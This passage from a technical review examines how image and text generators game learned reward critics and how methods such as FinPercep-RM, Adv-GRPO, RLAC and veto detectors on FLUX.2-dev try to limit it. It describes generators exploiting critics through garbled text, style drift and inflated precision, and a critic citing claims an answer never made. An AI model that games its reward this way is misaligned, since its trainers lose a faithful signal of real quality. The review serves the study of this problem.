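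|---|---|---|
| None | 71.832 | 0.632 |
| On CLIP-IQA | 70.456 | 0.615 |
| On FinPercep-RM, without stages | 71.982 | 0.645 |
| With maps based on pixel differences only | 72.123 | 0.638 |
| With the map and score added together instead of multiplied | 72.328 | 0.650 |
| With fixed size and gradually increasing loss weights | 72.842 | 0.648 |
| Complete method | 73.456 | 0.658 |

Without stages, the finer critic hardly improved MUSIQ but achieved half of the full gain in MANIQA. CLIP-IQA made both measures worse.

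The ablations don't show whether the critic needs a map. The ranking loss alone could teach a critic with a single output to notice local damage, but Liu and colleagues don't test such a critic on the same 30,000 images. It might work, since mixed images helped BigGAN's single-output discriminator about as much as they helped the U-Net, and ArtifactReward reduced malformed structures using one question about the whole image.

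### Were the measures independent of the reward?

The new critic started from CLIP-IQA, so CLIP-IQA was not an independent test. Scores from MUSIQ, MANIQA and LIQE, three quality models not used in training, rose after training on FinPercep-RM and fell after training on CLIP-IQA. This held on all four test datasets and with all three generators. LPIPS, which measures the distance from the original photograph, also improved with FinPercep-RM and worsened with CLIP-IQA on the two datasets that allow it. This is what we would expect if the generators gamed the simpler critic and really improved with the finer one.

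The independent measures also have weaknesses. Liu and colleagues themselves list MANIQA among the critics that miss local damage, and in the test by Hong and colleagues it usually gave the flawed image the higher score. A higher MANIQA score is therefore weak evidence that local faults are gone.

The scores also show an odd pattern. In the main results, 19 of the 24 MUSIQ scores for generators trained on either critic end in three consecutive rising digits, such as 123 or 456. None of the 12 scores for the untrained generators does, and ordinary measurements would end this way about 8 times in 1,000. The paper doesn't mention the pattern, so these results need independent replication before they can count as strong evidence.

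In the user study, people preferred DiT4SR trained on FinPercep-RM to the untrained version in 78.9% of comparisons for realism and 76.8% for fidelity. But they didn't compare it with DiT4SR trained on CLIP-IQA, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice the difference between the two critics.

In another experiment, avoiding the critic's gradient did not protect against gaming. Training DiT4SR with CLIP-IQA as the critic lowered its MANIQA score from 0.632 to 0.615 with ReFL, which differentiates through the critic, and to 0.602 with GRPO, which doesn't.

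### Retraining the critic against reference images

A critic that learns from a fixed dataset can't respond to exploits missing from that dataset. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore returns to adversarial training, as in a GAN. In its method, Adv-GRPO, the generator learns through GRPO while the critic learns to distinguish the generator's images from reference images. The generator is Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), and the references are eight images per prompt from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator.

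The first version retrains PickScore, the model of human preference. Mao and colleagues noticed that PickScore and similar critics gave many good reference images low scores, so they compare the average score of the generated images with that of the references. They treat a higher average for the generated images as a sign of gaming, and only then update the critic's last two visual layers, using the ordinary discriminator loss.

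For example, if the references average 22.0 and the generated images 21.8, PickScore stays frozen. If the generated images reach 22.3, the next updates lower their scores and raise the references' scores. An exploit doesn't trigger an update if it affects only a few images or appears while the generated images still average below the references.

The second version replaces PickScore with DINOv2, an earlier relative of DINOv3. DINOv2 itself stays frozen, and a small classifier $h$ learns to judge its features. It scores one feature vector that summarises the whole image, $f_{\text{image}}$, and a random selection of $n$ patch features, $f_j$:

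$$R = 0.7\,h(f_{\text{image}}) + \frac{0.3}{n}\sum_{j} h(f_j)$$

The classifier is trained to score reference images above 1 and generated images below −1, both as a whole and patch by patch. It is updated ten times for each generator update. A generated image that scores 0.4 as a whole and averages −0.2 across its patches gets a reward of 0.22. GRPO then applies a single advantage to the entire image, so the patch scores don't give each region its own feedback.

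A program that reads text can't be retrained in this way. For writing words in images, Mao and colleagues combined the text reader's score with a frozen measure of similarity to a reference image. Their result supports using references but isn't evidence for retraining critics.

Twelve experts compared pairs of images for 100 prompts in each setting. The table gives the paper's reported win rates for its own method.

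| Critic in Adv-GRPO | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained PickScore | Flow-GRPO on frozen PickScore | 70.0% for quality |
| Retrained PickScore | Untrained SD3 | 72.6% for beauty |
| Text reader and similarity | Flow-GRPO on the text reader alone | 85.3% for beauty |
| Text reader and similarity | Untrained SD3 | 77.6% for match with the prompt |
| Trained classifier on DINOv2 | Untrained SD3 | 72.4% for beauty |
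| Trained classifier on DINOv2 | Flow-GRPO on frozen DINO similarity | 66.3% for quality, 75.2% for beauty |
| Trained classifier on DINOv2 | Flow-GRPO on frozen PickScore | 93.5% for quality |

In the first row, the two generators reached nearly the same PickScore, 22.78 with the retrained critic and 22.82 with the frozen one, but people clearly preferred the images from the generator with the retrained critic. This preference can't be due to one generator having pushed its reward further, a possibility that complicates many similar comparisons.

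But the retrained critic was also the only one that had learned from Qwen-Image's pictures, so the generator may have improved partly by becoming more like Qwen-Image. A run with frozen PickScore and a frozen similarity reward would separate these effects, but Mao and colleagues don't report one. They do show that the references alone aren't enough. In more than 70% of comparisons, for both beauty and quality, people preferred the DINO-trained generator to one trained simply to imitate the references.

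Training on the DINO critic also improved SD3 on measures that were not part of the reward. Its accuracy at writing text rose from 0.59 to 0.69, and its GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69. The patches may not have contributed much to the method's success. Training on a similar critic built on SigLIP, which used only whole-image features, also produced better-looking examples, though Mao and colleagues give no scores for it.

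Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains. Compared with untrained SD3, the generator trained with the retrained PickScore still tends to produce lower-quality images, and the one rewarded for readable text produces slightly less attractive images. Retraining made PickScore work better than the frozen version but did not remove its original preferences.

The references also define what counts as good. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, the generator learned to draw anime. This is useful for changing style, but the critic will also reward any other feature that distinguishes the references, including Qwen-Image's own faults. The number of references seems to matter less. With 200 references, the generator's images were as similar to the references in DINO's features as with the full set.

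### A critic that has to prove its accusations

For long text, one alternative to reference examples is an outside check. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to name one likely error in an answer, and a *validator* then checks whether the error is real. If it is, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0; otherwise the rewards are swapped.

In one example, a generated biography says that a scholar was the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic wrongly flagged the claim that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it flagged the claim about the mosque, which was false because the prayer had taken place in a church hall.

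An answer is correct only if it meets every criterion, so its value is the minimum over all criteria. PURE uses the same minimum rule for reasoning steps. Checking every criterion is often too expensive, and for a computer program the number of possible tests is unlimited. Wu and colleagues instead train the critic to find the criterion that fails:

$$\max_{\pi_g}\,\min_{\pi_c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_g,\;c\sim\pi_c}\big[R(s,a,c)\big]$$

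Here $\pi_g$ is the generator, $\pi_c$ is the critic, $s$ is the prompt, $a$ is the answer and $c$ is the criterion that the critic proposes. $R$ is 1 if the validator finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Checking only the proposed criterion is equivalent to checking everything only if the critic always finds an error when there is one. If a biography has 30 facts and 3 are false, checking one fact at random would accept the biography 90% of the time, and a better critic would make acceptance rarer.

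For each prompt, the generator writes several answers, and training raises the probability of accepted answers relative to rejected ones. The critic learns in the same way from its successful and unsuccessful accusations. The critic could cheat by citing a false claim that the answer never made, so the validator first checks that the claim appears in the sentence the critic cites.

RLAC's critic locates the error, but the generator receives feedback only on whether the whole answer was accepted. Like FinPercep-RM and the DINO critic, RLAC uses location to improve the judgement, not to assign credit.

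### What the factuality and code results show

In the first task, generators wrote eight-sentence biographies. The validator used FactScore to check claims against Wikipedia. FactScore also supplied the test score, which is the share of an answer's facts that are correct. FactTune-FS is an earlier method that checks every fact, and ArmoRM is a frozen reward model. The results are for Qwen3-8B, a small language model.

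| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC made slightly fewer errors than FactTune-FS with less than a fifth of the checks. Over three runs with the smaller Qwen3-4B, RLAC averaged a FactScore of 0.831, against 0.793 for FactTune-FS, with standard deviations of about 0.016, so the advantage is probably real. But FactScore was used both to check outputs during training and to evaluate the results, so the test can't reveal errors that FactScore misses. FactTune-FS also trained on FactScore, so the comparison between the two methods is fair.

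The comparison with a frozen critic is less clear-cut. These results are for Qwen3-4B:

| Critic and validator | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Trained critic, random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic, real verdicts | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic, real verdicts | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

The frozen critic's generator achieved a slightly higher FactScore by stating fewer facts, which Wu and colleagues regard as inflated precision. This is a milder form of the failure in which a generator avoids errors by writing only "Thank you." The trained critic's generator also stated fewer facts than the original model (26.4 compared with 31.7), but more of them were correct.

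The critics' success rates are stronger evidence for retraining. Late in training, about 19% of the facts that the frozen critic flagged as wrong were actually wrong, compared with about 40% for the trained critic. In the test biographies, the generators had similar error rates: 17.5% of facts were wrong with the frozen critic and 18.3% with the trained one. The frozen critic therefore seems to have become little better than picking facts at random, although the comparison is rough because the success rates come from training and the error rates from testing.

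In the second task, the critic wrote a test case that it predicted a program would fail. The validator ran the test on both the program and a reference solution and compared the results. Since the datasets had no reference solutions, Wu and colleagues had a language model write them and kept those that passed the existing tests.

RLAC raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average score on several programming benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on the dataset's own tests gave an average of 55.9, although it used about eleven times as many problems. The benchmarks have their own tests, so they are a more independent check than the biographies, but the improvement is small.

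Here too, Wu and colleagues froze the critic. The share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, the generator reached 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one. The difference is two problems, too few to show that retraining improved the programs.

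When the validator's verdicts were random, the generator ended up slightly worse than before training, even though the critic kept learning. The method therefore depends heavily on its validator, and it suits facts and programs better than images, where few qualities can be checked. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) combines the two proposals in mathematics, training a critic alongside the generator to judge short slices of a solution.

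### Can a critic forget old faults?

A co-trained critic learns mostly from the generator's current outputs. Suppose the critic learns to reject garbled lettering, and the generator eventually stops producing it. The critic's later training data then contains no examples of this fault, and learning to detect other faults may weaken its ability to detect this one. The generator could then start producing garbled lettering again, and the cycle could repeat.

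Mixing outputs from earlier rounds into the critic's training data would reduce this risk. Adv-GRPO limits it by training only two layers of PickScore or a small classifier on top of frozen features, but this also limits which new faults the critic can learn to detect. Neither Mao and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report testing a final critic on outputs from earlier in training, so the size of this risk is unknown.

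Even a critic that retains everything it has learned may push the generator towards changes people can't see, as the classifiers used to train StyleGAN2 did. A retrained critic helps people only if the easiest way for the generator to score well with it is to make a visible improvement.

### Rewards written against known exploits

A more direct approach is to look for exploits and write a test for each one. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this for FLUX.2-dev, a recent open image generator, in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Their main critic, a model of human preference, learned from about five million votes on Arena, their company's website, where people choose between two images without knowing which models made them.

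Training on this critic alone made images more decorative but less faithful to the prompt. Ban and colleagues therefore added two checklists, which a vision-language model answers for each image. The first checks that everything the prompt requests is present. The second checks for anything the image shouldn't contain, and applies only to strict prompts, which leave little room for additions, such as a request for a logo with no background. It doesn't apply to open prompts such as "cat in red moccasins".

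After training with these rewards, they examined 205 failures and found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled text nobody had requested, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration. They wrote a detector for each exploit. The text detector checks a single image, while the style detector compares the new image with one from the original generator, because style drift is hard to detect from one image.

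The detectors act as vetoes. If $z$ is an image's preference score relative to the average and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds an exploit, the score becomes

$$\bar{z} = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

An image with garbled text and a preference score of +1.2 gets 0 instead. If its score was −0.5, it stays at −0.5, since raising it to 0 would reward the garbled text. Images without the exploit get no bonus, so the generator can't get reward just by passing the detectors.

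The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash, as judge, preferred the trained generator's images to the original's. PickScore is an alternative to the critic trained on Arena votes.

| Training | With the Arena critic | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| With both checklists | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Also with detectors as extra rewards | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Also with detectors as vetoes | 63.5% | 57.1% |
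| Average of the two generators trained without detectors and with vetoes | 66.0% | 62.6% |

Adding the detectors as ordinary rewards did serious damage. The vetoes avoided this but didn't raise the win rate above what the checklists had achieved. Ban and colleagues report overall win rates, not how often the two exploits still occurred, so it isn't clear how well the detectors worked. The generator trained with vetoes did win more often because of clean text, in 9% of cases compared with 3%. Averaging the weights of the two generators gave the best result, perhaps because they failed on different prompts.

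These figures come from single training runs, and for each run Ban and colleagues chose the best of five saved versions using the same 1,000 test prompts. Live votes on Arena provide a better test. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1133 to 1190 with the checklists and to 1202 after the final averaging. On the usual Elo scale, the total gain of 69 points means people would choose the trained generator's image over the original's about 60% of the time. Only the last 12 points could have come from the vetoes, and that gain is within the reported uncertainty of about 13 points.

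Real people cast these votes, so the gain isn't just an increase in a model's score. But the voters and prompts come from the same website that supplied the critic's training data, so people with other tastes or requests might see less improvement.

Detectors can cover only the exploits that somebody has noticed. Ban and colleagues had to train a generator once to expose the exploits and then train again. The second run could have produced new exploits, which would have required another round of inspection. Each detector also has to be restricted to the prompts where it is relevant, because photorealism is a fault in a storybook illustration but not in a portrait photograph. When the detectors were applied to every prompt, the win rate with the Arena critic fell from 63.5% to 55.9%.

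### Critics trained to resist small changes

None of these methods directly addresses adversarial perturbations, the tiny changes that alter a critic's score but not a person's judgement. The standard remedy for image classifiers is *adversarial training*:

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\, \ell\big(D_\phi(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

For each training image $x$ with correct label $y$, the inner step searches for the change $\delta$, of size at most $\varepsilon$, that most increases the critic's error $\ell$. The outer step adjusts the critic's weights $\phi$ so that it still gives the right answer, which trains it to ignore patterns too faint to matter.

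*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) showed that following the gradient of a classifier trained in this way from a starting image produces recognisable objects, without a separate generator. An ordinary classifier's gradient mostly adds noise that raises the score. This suggests that a robust critic would also give more useful feedback to a generator that learns from the critic's gradient. But the paper changed the pixels of individual images and didn't train a generator against the classifier for thousands of steps, which would give the generator far more opportunity to find weaknesses.

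Training a critic on randomly changed images takes less computation than training it on images altered to fool it, but gives much weaker protection. Ban and colleagues slightly varied the brightness, contrast and colour of their critic's training images and added faint noise. If the score is equally sensitive to each of an image's $n$ values, changing them up or down at random typically moves the score $\sqrt{n}$ times less than changing each by the same amount in the worst direction. For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, that is about 887 times less. A critic can therefore cope with random noise and still be vulnerable to a pattern chosen to fool it.

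Full adversarial training is limited too, because it protects only against changes smaller than $\varepsilon$. An oversaturated sky, a missing background or a storybook drawing turned into a photograph changes the image far more than that, so a critic that resists every invisible pattern can still prefer an image with one of these faults.
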